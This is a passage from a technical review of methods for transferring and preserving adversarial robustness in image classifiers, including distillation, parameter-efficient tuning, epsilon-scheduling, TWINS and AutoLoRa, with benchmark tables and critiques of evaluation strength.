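Chan and colleagues argue that a student with the same gradients as its teacher has the same upper bound on robustness. This doesn't establish that the student keeps the teacher's robustness, since its robustness could be far below that bound. The gradients also describe only the effect of tiny changes to clean images, whereas the attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8 steps.

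Input gradients may be a workable basis for a defence. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) used AutoAttack to test a related method that penalizes the size of the gradient. Adding further attacks to AutoAttack raised its success rate by only 0.08%. IGAM needs the same kind of test.

### Imitating a robust teacher's features

Vaishnavi and colleagues had the student copy the teacher's features instead. Their method, robust representation matching (RRM), trains a new network on clean images with the loss

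$$\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(S(x),y\big) + d\big(g_S(x),\,g_T(x)\big),$$

where S(x) is the student's prediction, g_S and g_T are the features that student and teacher pass to their last layers, and d is a distance. This is nearly the same loss as the feature penalty of Shafahi and colleagues, but the student starts from random weights and can have any architecture.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 student trained with RRM from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher reached 80.3% clean and 48.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. Adversarially training the ResNet-50 itself gave 85.5% and 48.4%. The student's robust accuracy is far higher than the about 18% kept with the feature penalty, probably because the teacher had already been adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. RRM transfers robustness between architectures on one task, so using it on a new task requires a teacher that is robust on that task.

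The saving also depends on which form of adversarial training RRM is compared with. Training the student took 32 minutes, against 30 hours for the original form. A faster form took just over three hours and did better on both measures (83.7% and 50.5%). With the teacher's training time included, RRM was on average 2.7 times as fast as the faster form.

Results were weaker on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broader ones. With an AlexNet teacher and an ℓ2 budget of 3, a ResNet-50 student reached 88.2% clean and 67.9% robust accuracy, compared with 95.5% and 84.4% for adversarial training. The student was also less robust than a smaller network, an adversarially trained AlexNet, which reached 75.2% robust accuracy. Students much simpler than their teachers also did badly.

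Vaishnavi and colleagues also showed that a weak attack can make a model look robust. Ordinary distillation trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities, often after dividing both networks' scores by a "temperature", here 30. At test time the student's scores are not divided, and they are so large that the gradient vanishes. An attack on these scores left the student with considerable robust accuracy. When the attack divided the scores by 30 again, which changes no prediction, a student with a ResNet-18 teacher had a robust accuracy of only 2.8%. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) also found that ordinary distillation fails to preserve robustness, and proposed aligning input gradients to fix this.

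### Defending against attacks on a public encoder

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, February 2026) assumes a weaker attacker. The attacker downloads a public backbone and crafts perturbations that disrupt its features, without knowing the new task or seeing the finished classifier. The defender starts from standard self-supervised backbones (pretrained without labels), so there is no robustness to inherit.

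Their method, ZePAD, combines three backbones, each with its own head. Two are public backbones from different pretraining methods, which the defender fine-tunes adversarially. The loss combines classification error under attack with a term that keeps the distances between attacked images similar to those between clean ones. The third backbone trains only on the defender's clean images. If m is the highest class probability from a branch, the weight of its vote is proportional to

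$$c = m\,e^{3(m-0.5)} ,$$

so a branch that is 90% sure counts six times as much as one that is 50% sure. The idea is that the clean branch will be most confident on clean images and the other two on attacked ones.

ZePAD still needs one round of adversarial training, but this can take place on another dataset. After adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, Lei and colleagues report these averages over 11 pretraining methods. Cells give clean accuracy / accuracy under their main attack, at 10/255:

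| New task | Undefended backbone | ZePAD |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (objects) | 82.6 / 52.0 | 84.9 / 73.2 |
| Animals-10 | 88.5 / 54.2 | 92.1 / 73.9 |
| GTSRB | 79.2 / 17.2 | 83.3 / 55.0 |
| ImageNet20 | 63.1 / 33.2 | 65.3 / 51.3 |
| SVHN | 66.4 / 13.1 | 77.1 / 59.5 |

This attack is much weaker than the ones above, as the results on undefended models show. PGD on the finished network at 8/255 reduces a standard classifier to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas this attack leaves a standard backbone with 52% on STL-10, even with a slightly larger budget.

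Some of the gain comes from using backbones that the attacker didn't target. In one test on Animals-10, combining three backbones with no adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4%. Adversarial fine-tuning raised it further, to 74.7%.

The "zero sacrifice" in clean accuracy is also relative to a single undefended backbone. Removing the clean branch lowered ZePAD's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5% in the same test, slightly below the undefended backbone's 85.0%. The adversarially tuned branches lose accuracy, and the clean branch, a third network, makes up for it. Three standard backbones voting together would be a fairer baseline.

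Lei and colleagues also test a white-box scenario, but the results above assume that the attacker can't see the defence. The clean branch would be an obvious target for an attacker who could compute gradients through all three branches, because it has no adversarial training. If an attack raised that branch's confidence in a wrong class to almost 100% while the other two had 60% confidence in the right one, the clean branch would have 73% of the vote.

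The robustness of such a system is hard to test. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found that some composite networks resist PGD and even AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks only because their gradients are uninformative. Attacks that don't use gradients can succeed against these networks, although combining the networks at random defeats those attacks too.

### Clean accuracy and the strength of the tests

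Four of the five methods have results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞ against an attacker with full access. The architectures differ, so small differences mean little:

| Method | Source of robustness | Clean | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 itself | 87.3 | 45.8 | PGD, 20 steps |
| Feature penalty, λ_d = 0.005 | CIFAR-100 backbone | 79.4 | 17.6 | PGD, 20 steps |
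| CARTL, 8 blocks | CIFAR-100 backbone | 91.3 | 29.3 | PGD, 100 steps |
| IGAM, enlarged images | Tiny-ImageNet teacher | 88.7 | 43.0 | PGD, 100 steps |
| RRM | CIFAR-10 teacher | 80.3 | 48.7 | Adaptive PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts |

Standard training of a similar network reaches about 95% accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy is about 4 points lower with CARTL, 6 with IGAM and 16 with the feature penalty. With RRM, it is 5 points lower even than with adversarial training of the same ResNet-50.

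None of the main results for the five methods uses the full AutoAttack. RRM comes closest, as it was tested with one of AutoAttack's four attacks, but that attack relies on the cross-entropy loss and can miss the same perturbations as plain PGD. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), a defence called GAIR-AT had 67.3% robust accuracy under PGD and 63.1% under the adaptive version with cross-entropy, but only 46.5% under the same kind of attack with a loss that ignores the scale of the model's scores.

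The robust accuracy figures for the feature penalty and CARTL are probably a few points too high, as is usual with PGD. CARTL's lead over plain fine-tuning seems more reliable than its exact robust accuracy, because limiting the weights should make a network less prone to the extreme confidence that misleads PGD. IGAM's results could be overstated by much more.

Tests with AutoAttack have confirmed that a linear head trained on clean images can inherit robustness from a backbone pretrained for this purpose. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, pretrained backbones to give similar features to several versions of an image, including an attacked one and one with only its fine detail. They also trained the backbones to predict labels obtained by grouping similar images. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100,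 a linear head trained on clean images was about 3.4 points more accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255 with these backbones than with those from earlier self-supervised methods.

*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) trains a preprocessor that cleans up images before they reach the unchanged backbone. The paper proves a bound similar to that of Nern and colleagues, so a preprocessor that reduces how far attacks move the features can protect many tasks. However, the preprocessor itself must be trained adversarially.

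## Is a robust backbone needed if the new task is trained adversarially anyway?

Adversarial fine-tuning can make a standard backbone fairly robust, so a robust backbone isn't strictly necessary, but it usually leads to higher robust accuracy. The advantage is largest when most of the backbone stays frozen, and it can nearly vanish when every weight is trained on plenty of images. Standard backbones pretrained on far more data sometimes match robust ones, especially if the attack strength rises gradually during fine-tuning.

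### Early gains over training from scratch

Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks could classify all their attacked training images correctly, but only 45.8% of attacked test images. More data might close this gap, and Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) wanted to know whether that data could come from another task (*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*).

They adversarially pretrained a wide ResNet on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then adversarially fine-tuned all its weights on CIFAR for only five epochs. The baseline trained adversarially from scratch for 100 epochs. These are the clean / robust accuracies under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 in ℓ∞:

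| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3 / 45.8 | 59.1 / 24.3 |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1 / 57.4 | 59.2 / 33.5 |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 and 9.2 points, and clean accuracy almost didn't change. Adversarially training only the last layer on the new task gave 46.6% and 26.1% robust accuracy, slightly more than training a whole network from scratch did.

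The gain depends little on ImageNet containing the CIFAR classes. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from the pretraining data of a smaller network, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about one point. The gain also persists under a stronger attack. An outside evaluator used 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts on 1,000 test images, which lowered robust accuracy from 57.4% to 52.9%.

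However, the baseline had no pretraining, while the pretrained network was trained on over a million extra images. The gain therefore combines the effect of more data with the effect of adversarial training on that data. Separating the two requires a comparison with a standard backbone that gets the same adversarial fine-tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that pretraining without attacks gave no substantial robustness, but they report no figures for it. *Adversarial Robustness* (2020) later found that self-supervised adversarial pretraining also improves results on new tasks.

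### Six tuning methods from robust and standard backbones

Hua and colleagues made the missing comparison. They adversarially fine-tuned standard and robust ImageNet backbones at 8/255, using the same six methods as in their experiments with clean fine-tuning. The table shows robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD at the same strength (standard → robust backbone):

| Method | CIFAR-10, ViT | CIFAR-10, Swin | Caltech-256, ViT | Caltech-256, Swin |
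|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.5 → 51.6 | 51.8 → 59.1 | 25.9 → 36.7 | 34.8 → 49.1 |
| Adapters | 29.1 → 52.6 | 32.8 → 55.7 | 10.9 → 46.5 | 10.3 → 52.7 |
| LoRA | 47.7 → 56.3 | 47.7 → 56.9 | 1.1 → 45.2 | 0.3 → 50.3 |
| Bias terms | 31.2 → 52.9 | 35.0 → 56.9 | 16.1 → 47.2 | 1.4 → 52.4 |
| Visual prompts | 31.4 → 54.3 | 35.1 → 57.4 | 9.9 → 46.8 | 18.4 → 53.1 |
| Linear probing | 0.2 → 35.8 | 1.6 → 37.3 | 0.5 → 48.2 | 0.6 → 54.5 |

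The robust backbone outperforms the standard one in all 24 comparisons. With a standard backbone, no parameter-efficient method reaches 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256, and linear probing fails almost completely on both datasets, as one would expect if an attacker can change the frozen features a lot.

The case for robust pretraining is much weaker with full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the robust ViT gains only one point and the robust Swin gains seven. On Caltech-256, the gains are 11 and 14 points. CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 training images per class, compared with only 57 for Caltech-256 in this experiment, so perhaps a network can learn most of its robustness from the new task when there is enough data. The two datasets also differ in resolution and number of classes, so this is only a guess.

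A robust backbone also changes which method is best. With a standard backbone, full fine-tuning gives the highest robust accuracy in all four columns, but with a robust one it does so only for Swin on CIFAR-10. Adapters on a robust backbone beat full fine-tuning of a standard one by 2 to 4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 18 to 21 on Caltech-256. A developer with many tasks can therefore use adapters to save storage and still get a more robust classifier.

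Some of the worst results look like failed training runs, so they provide little evidence about whether robust features are needed. With LoRA on a standard backbone, clean accuracy on Caltech-256 was 1.0% for ViT and 0.3% for Swin, roughly chance level for 257 classes. The same method reached over 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Hua and colleagues also tried CLIP, a ViT trained to match two billion images with their captions, to see whether more data could replace robust pretraining. With full fine-tuning, it reached 45.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5.3% on Caltech-256, below even the standard ImageNet backbone. They concluded that a small robust model is a better starting point than a larger non-robust one. But CLIP's clean accuracy on Caltech-256 was only 37.2%, so poor training may be the cause here too.

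### Better parameter-efficient methods

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FullLoRA*, investigated why LoRA works poorly with standard backbones by comparing the weights of a ViT-B after standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The largest differences were in the scale and bias of the normalisation layers before each attention and feed-forward block. LoRA doesn't update those layers, so it has to compensate with small corrections to other weights.

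Their remedy puts a trainable normalisation layer (LN) in front of each correction. If W is a frozen weight matrix and BA is LoRA's correction to it, the output for an input x becomes

$$h = Wx + BA\,\mathrm{LN}(x).$$

Yuan and colleagues added this module to the patch embedding layer, the attention and feed-forward blocks, and the classification head. Starting from a standard ViT-B, they came within one or two points of full adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, including under AutoAttack, while training about 5% as many parameters.

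This shows that parameter-efficient methods don't always need a robust backbone. But CIFAR-10 is the easy case, where plain LoRA was already within three or four points of full fine-tuning in Hua and colleagues' experiment. A method that matches full fine-tuning of a standard backbone may also still do worse than a robust one. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (2024), which uses a second network to generate the LoRA corrections, reports higher robust accuracy than earlier parameter-efficient methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

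Results for visual prompts need extra care because *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024) found that traditional adversarial defences for prompt tuning give attacks misleading gradients. This probably has little effect on Hua and colleagues' results, since they compute their attacks through the prompts. On CIFAR-10 with a robust Swin, their robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD by five points for visual prompts and four for full fine-tuning, which is an ordinary difference between the two attacks.

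### A benchmark of 40 backbones

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers far more backbones and gives a less favourable picture of robust pretraining. It tests 40 backbones with two losses (classic adversarial training and TRADES) on six datasets of about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each: Aircraft, Caltech-101, Cars, Flowers, Pets and a set of satellite images. It trains each combination in three ways: linear probing for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and full fine-tuning for 50 epochs.

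All fine-tuning uses ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255. The five tests measure accuracy on clean images, on natural corruptions, and under AutoAttack in three norms (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1). With six datasets, that gives 30 results for each of the 80 pairs of backbone and loss. The main ranking uses the Borda score, which adds up how many places above last a pair ranks on each of the 30 results.

Robust backbones took the top four places after five epochs of full fine-tuning and the top eight in linear probing. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best robust backbone ranked only ninth, and a standard ConvNeXt-B, a large convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, ranked first.

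That ranking puts robust pretraining at a disadvantage, because all five robust backbones were pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, the usual 1,000-class version. ImageNet-22k has about ten times as many images. A standard ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-1k finished tenth, directly behind its robust counterpart, so the gap between first and ninth place mostly reflects the amount of pretraining data.

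Five architectures have both a standard and a robust version pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The benchmark also gives the sum of each pair's 30 accuracies. The table shows this sum divided by 30, in per cent, for the better of the two losses (standard → robust backbone). These averages combine accuracy on clean, corrupted and attacked images, so they are not robust accuracies.

| Architecture | Linear probing, 50 epochs | Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs |
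|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.6 → 20.6 | 10.9 → 22.0 | 29.6 → 39.3 |
| DeiT-S | 9.9 → 30.4 | 18.0 → 12.7 | 28.0 → 44.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 14.6 → 25.2 | 18.4 → 25.8 | 52.0 → 49.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 18.7 → 11.3 | 21.4 → 11.2 | 54.7 → 55.4 |
| ViT-B | 14.5 → 5.8 | 13.9 → 9.5 | 41.7 → 30.9 |

Robust pretraining helps the three smaller networks (25 to 30 million parameters) in seven of nine cases. It helps the two larger ones (80 to 90 million) in only one of six cases, and by less than a point. For ConvNeXt-B, moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-22k raises the average after 50 epochs from 54.7% to 66.0%, far more than robust pretraining does. More data doesn't always help either, since the standard ViT-B does worse with ImageNet-22k (30.7%) than with ImageNet-1k.

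The first two columns are low in every row. One reason is that the benchmark uses batches of 1,042 images, so five epochs update the weights only between 5 and 35 times, depending on the dataset. This tests extremely short training, and most of the resulting networks would be useless in practice.

Low accuracies also distort the Borda ranking. In linear probing, EfficientNet-B0, a small standard network, came ninth and tenth with average accuracies of 3.3% and 1.8%. A classifier that gives almost every image the same label has very low accuracy, but attacks can hardly lower it further. Such a classifier can outrank much better ones whose accuracy falls to zero under attack. This probably happened here, and it may also have helped the large robust backbones into the top eight.

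The benchmark also suggests that developers who have a robust backbone should switch losses between pretraining and fine-tuning. On five of the six datasets, the best result with a robust backbone came from switching. But in all five cases the switch was from classic adversarial training to TRADES, which was the better fine-tuning loss overall anyway.

### Why fixed-strength attacks hold standard backbones back

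Methods such as RoLI, TWINS and AutoLoRA start from a robust backbone and try to preserve its robustness during adversarial fine-tuning. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, instead asked why standard backbones do so badly. They adversarially fine-tuned six of them on five datasets, updating all weights for 50 epochs.

When training used full-strength attacks from the start, the networks were slow to start learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. With attacks of 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, epoch 25 on Cars and past epoch 30 on Aircraft. Longer delays tended to go with lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9. Ngnawé and colleagues think strong attacks distort useful pretrained features before the network has adapted to the task.

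Their solution, Epsilon-Scheduling, starts with clean images and raises the attack strength slowly. If the target strength is ε_g, the strength in epoch t is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\varepsilon_g & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2,\end{cases}$$

with T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. With a target of 4/255, for example, the attack in epoch 22 has a strength of 1.6/255.

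Ngnawé and colleagues also propose a measure called expected robustness, which is the average accuracy over all attack strengths from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon .$$

In practice, they measure accuracy at every step of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. Here are the results for a standard Swin-B at 4/255, as clean / robust / expected accuracy:

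| Dataset | Fixed strength | Scheduled strength |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7 / 4.8 / 6.1 | 73.8 / 32.0 / 53.8 |
| Cars | 60.2 / 29.7 / 44.7 | 84.7 / 43.2 / 66.4 |
| CUB (birds) | 72.3 / 41.9 / 57.6 | 82.3 / 41.6 / 63.8 |
| Stanford Dogs | 61.9 / 26.9 / 44.2 | 72.7 / 24.3 / 48.5 |
| Caltech-256 | 80.0 / 57.2 / 69.2 | 85.4 / 56.4 / 72.0 |

On Aircraft, scheduling turns a useless classifier into a decent one. On Caltech-256, birds and dogs, where fixed-strength training already worked, scheduling raises clean accuracy by 5 to 11 points but slightly lowers robust accuracy. The pattern is similar for the other backbones. At 4/255, clean accuracy and expected robustness rise in all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset, but robust accuracy falls in nine. At 8/255, where fixed-strength training usually fails, scheduling improves robust accuracy in nearly every case.

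These figures come from a ten-step attack similar to PGD, but AutoAttack barely changes them. It lowers the scheduled Swin's robust accuracy from 32.0% to 31.4% on Aircraft and from 43.2% to 42.0% on Cars.

Increasing the attack strength gradually seems to matter more than training on clean images first. With Swin on Cars, switching abruptly from clean images to full-strength attacks at epoch 12 left only 1.9% clean accuracy. Raising the strength gradually from the first epoch until epoch 30 gave 78.4% clean and 44.7% robust accuracy, well above the fixed-strength result. Ngnawé and colleagues chose the default values of T₁ and T₂ from Swin's behaviour on Aircraft, so their most striking result isn't an independent test. Other values worked just as well, though. Starting the increase at epoch 5 and ending it at epoch 25 gave 81.1% clean and 48.6% robust accuracy on Cars.

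Expected robustness suits a system that receives perturbations of many sizes, most of them below the limit. Someone who deliberately attacks a classifier has no reason to stay below the limit, so ordinary robust accuracy is more relevant in that case. Scheduling slightly reduced the dog classifier's robust accuracy.

### Scheduled standard backbones against robust ones

Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned four robust backbones, which allows a direct comparison with non-robust ones. The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255 for robust backbones fine-tuned with fixed-strength attacks, which work best for them, and for non-robust backbones fine-tuned with the schedule.

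| Architecture | Aircraft: robust | Standard | CLIP | Cars: robust | Standard | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.8 | 11.1 | | 45.8 | 19.3 | |
| ViT-B | 43.3 | 13.2 | 33.9 | 49.3 | 19.1 | 58.6 |
| Swin-B | 56.5 | 32.0 | | 60.1 | 43.2 | |
| ConvNeXt-B | 62.0 | 38.0 | 50.7 | 68.4 | 57.7 | 74.1 |

Robust ImageNet backbones lead standard ones by 24 to 31 points on Aircraft and 11 to 30 on Cars. On Caltech-256, the lead is 6 points for ConvNeXt-B, 14 for ResNet-50 and 16 for ViT-B. Scheduling closes most of the gap in clean accuracy, but the gap in robustness remains large. With scheduling, the standard Swin reaches 73.8% clean accuracy on Aircraft, compared with 74.0% for the robust one, and the standard ConvNeXt-B is four points ahead in clean accuracy on Caltech-256.

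The amount of pretraining data can't explain these leads. The standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B both come from ImageNet-1k, and both versions of Swin also saw ImageNet-22k. The standard ConvNeXt-B had seen ImageNet-22k and the robust one hadn't, yet the robust one was still more robust. (Hua and colleagues took their robust Swin from the same public collection but describe it as pretrained on ImageNet-1k. If it was the same network, extra data may account for part of their Swin gains.)

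CLIP is the exception on Cars, where both CLIP backbones, with scheduling, beat the robust backbone of the same architecture by 6 and 9 points. The CLIP ConvNeXt also has higher clean accuracy on Cars, at 90.9% against 86.1%. On Aircraft and Caltech-256, the robust backbones still lead by 9 to 14 points. CLIP's training data may contain many captioned photographs of cars, which would explain the Cars result.

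The training procedure explains most of CLIP's apparent failure in Hua and colleagues' study. On Caltech-256 at 8/255, Ngnawé and colleagues got 23.0% clean and 7.3% robust accuracy from fixed-strength fine-tuning of CLIP's ViT, about as poor as in the earlier study. With the schedule, it reached 70.7% and 33.7%, close to the 71.0% and 36.7% that Hua and colleagues' robust ViT reached after full fine-tuning. CLIP is still well short of the 48.2% robust accuracy that the robust ViT reached with linear probing.

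These large leads are harder to reconcile with the benchmark, where robust pretraining didn't help ConvNeXt-B and hurt ViT-B. The benchmark's averages include clean accuracy, corruptions and two norms that the fine-tuning didn't cover, which may favour standard backbones. The robust networks also came from different sources. The benchmark's robust ViT-B averaged only 25.8% after 50 epochs of classic adversarial training, whereas the one in Ngnawé and colleagues' study reached 63.0% clean and 43.3% robust accuracy on Aircraft, one of the harder datasets. Something may have gone wrong with the benchmark's network or its tuning. The newer comparison is better evidence about accuracy under the attack used in training because it reports each dataset and test separately.

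Whether to apply the schedule to a robust backbone depends on whether developers need clean or robust accuracy more. On Aircraft at 4/255, it raised the robust ConvNeXt-B's clean accuracy from 78.3% to 80.2% but lowered its robust accuracy from 62.0% to 49.7%. Twelve epochs on clean images presumably destroy some of the backbone's initial robustness.

### When robust pretraining pays

Adversarial fine-tuning takes about the same compute per epoch from a robust backbone as from a standard one, and several robust ImageNet models are free to download. For most developers, the choice depends mainly on whether a published robust model exists in an architecture they can use. If it does, trying it adds little cost.

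With a frozen backbone or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a robust backbone is close to essential. The results in *FullLoRA* weaken the case for one on CIFAR-10, but on Caltech-256 the alternatives perform much worse. When training makes only a few passes through a small dataset, a robust backbone is a sensible choice for networks the size of a ResNet-50, but the evidence for larger networks is weak.

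With full fine-tuning for tens of epochs on a few thousand images, a robust backbone usually gives higher robust accuracy at the full attack strength. A standard ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-22k may well be better overall if clean accuracy and accuracy under natural corruptions matter as much as robustness to attacks. With thousands of images per class, as on CIFAR-10, the difference in robust accuracy can be as small as one point.

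Adversarial pretraining is much harder to justify for a single task. It takes several times the compute of standard pretraining on the same images, and in the benchmark, pretraining a standard ConvNeXt-B on more images brought a larger average gain. The extra compute is easier to justify for an organisation that will reuse one frozen backbone for many tasks, since standard backbones do worst when frozen. Whether it is also justified for very large models is a separate question.

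Linear probing is safer for choosing among robust backbones, or among standard ones, than for deciding between the two kinds. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* found it to be the best low-compute predictor of results after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, particularly with TRADES. But robust backbones took all of the first eight places in linear probing and none of the first eight after full fine-tuning.

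## How can adversarial fine-tuning keep what a robust backbone already has?

Full adversarial fine-tuning can discard some of the robustness that a backbone gained in pretraining. Three methods are designed to prevent this. TWINS keeps using the feature statistics from ImageNet, AutoLoRa updates the backbone only on attacked images, and RoLI trains the head before the rest of the network. They usually raise robust accuracy by less than three points over ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. RoLI has a larger average gain, but most of it comes from Stanford Dogs, where training only a linear head does just as well. Robust accuracies below are for ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

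### Holding the backbone in place

*TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) first tested two simpler remedies. Both were tried on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet at 4/255, with all weights adversarially fine-tuned for 60 epochs. One was the feature penalty that Shafahi and colleagues had used with clean fine-tuning, now applied to attacked images. The other was to keep training on attacked images from the pretraining data alongside those of the new task.

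On CIFAR-10, neither remedy improved clean accuracy or robust accuracy under AutoAttack. On Caltech-256, both raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the remedies constrain the backbone too strongly for it to learn the new task. That can't be the full explanation, because they searched over the strength of each constraint and reported the most robust result. They should have found a gentler constraint if one had helped.

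### TWINS: two sets of normalisation statistics

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, each of these layers subtracts each feature's average over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of these statistics for use at test time. In ordinary fine-tuning, statistics from the new task gradually replace those from ImageNet.

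TWINS runs two networks that share all their weights but normalise differently. The frozen network always uses the ImageNet statistics, and the adaptive network uses those of the current batch.

1. Attack a batch of B images with PGD, using the adaptive network's gradients.
2. Pass half of the attacked images through the adaptive network.
3. Pass the other half through the frozen network.
4. Add the two losses and update the shared weights.

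With f_a for the adaptive network, f_f for the frozen one and x̃ for an attacked image, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B/2} L\big(f_a(\tilde x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_{i=B/2+1}^{B} L\big(f_f(\tilde x_i),y_i\big).$$

Splitting the batch keeps the cost almost the same as that of ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. At test time, only the adaptive network makes predictions.

Liu and colleagues think this works partly because the ImageNet statistics contain information about robustness. When they gave the frozen network means of 0 and standard deviations of 1 instead, clean and robust accuracy both fell. But this change switches off normalisation in a network whose weights depend on it, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to robustness. The network without the ImageNet statistics still sometimes beat ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, for example on CIFAR-100 and Stanford Dogs, so those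 statistics can't be the only benefit.

Their other explanation concerns the size of the gradients. Doubling a weight vector w in front of a batch normalisation layer doubles both the feature and its standard deviation, so the layer's output stays the same. With u = w/‖w‖ for the direction of w, it follows that

$$\|\nabla_{w} L\|=\frac{1}{\|w\|}\,\|\nabla_{u} L\| .$$

Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks w, which makes the gradients larger but also noisier. With fixed statistics, shrinking w no longer has this effect, so larger gradients must come from directions that reduce the loss faster. Liu and colleagues measured much larger gradients with TWINS than with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on three datasets, without a clear increase in relative noise.

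The TWINS paper argues that larger gradients help the network move away from its pretrained weights sooner, and that steadier gradients reduce robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training. The weights did move away from their pretrained values faster with TWINS. This is in some tension with the aim of preserving what the backbone learned in pretraining, and suggests that TWINS may work mainly by improving optimization.

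The table compares ordinary adversarial fine-tuning with TWINS (ordinary → TWINS). The last two columns show how many points of robust accuracy TWINS gains under ten-step PGD, first at the end of training and then at each method's best epoch.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PGD gain, last epoch | PGD gain, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8 → 91.2 | 48.5 → 49.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
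| CIFAR-100 | 69.5 → 70.7 | 23.5 → 26.7 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Caltech-256 | 75.9 → 76.9 | 43.9 → 43.7 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| CUB (birds) | 65.7 → 68.1 | 22.8 → 22.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Stanford Dogs | 60.1 → 65.0 | 12.3 → 14.4 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| **Mean** | **72.2 → 74.4** | **30.2 → 31.4** | **1.8** | **0.6** |

With classic adversarial training, TWINS raises clean accuracy on every dataset, by 2.2 points on average. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rises by 1.2 points on average but falls slightly on Caltech-256 and CUB. With the TRADES loss instead, the average gains are 1.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.7 points in robust accuracy.

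Much of the gain in robust accuracy comes from less overfitting. On at least four of the five datasets, the main results are from the last epoch, when ordinary fine-tuning has already passed its peak. Comparing each method's best epoch instead reduces the average PGD gain from 1.8 points to 0.6. A developer could get much of the benefit by stopping ordinary fine-tuning early, which requires only a few held-out images.

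The 3.3-point AutoAttack gain on CIFAR-100 also looks like an outlier. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with backbones pretrained at 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, and TWINS gained only 0.8 to 1.2 points. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse with the 4/255 backbone than with either the 1/255 or 2/255 backbone, so that run was probably unlucky.

### AutoLoRa: a separate branch for clean images

The TRADES loss trains the backbone to classify clean images correctly and to give similar predictions on attacked ones. In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of these two terms during fine-tuning. It was low, so the terms pushed the weights in nearly unrelated or even opposing directions. The similarity was somewhat higher with TWINS, which was also more robust. Xu et al. concluded that the conflict makes training unstable and limits robustness.

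AutoLoRa gives clean images their own path through the network. It adds a low-rank correction BA to the backbone weights θ, as in LoRA, but only when the input is a clean image. Attacked images go through the backbone without the correction. With θ̄ for a copy of the backbone weights that receives no gradient, the loss is

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\bar\theta+BA}(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda_1)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),\,f_{\bar\theta+BA}(x)\big).$$

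One cross-entropy term trains the branch and the shared head on clean images, and the other trains the backbone and the head on attacked images. The KL term makes the branch a teacher by drawing the backbone's predictions on attacked images towards the branch's predictions on clean ones. The branch adds less than 5% to the number of trainable parameters, and the developer removes it after training.

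Xu and colleagues also set the loss weights automatically. If a is the share of clean training images that the branch classifies correctly, then

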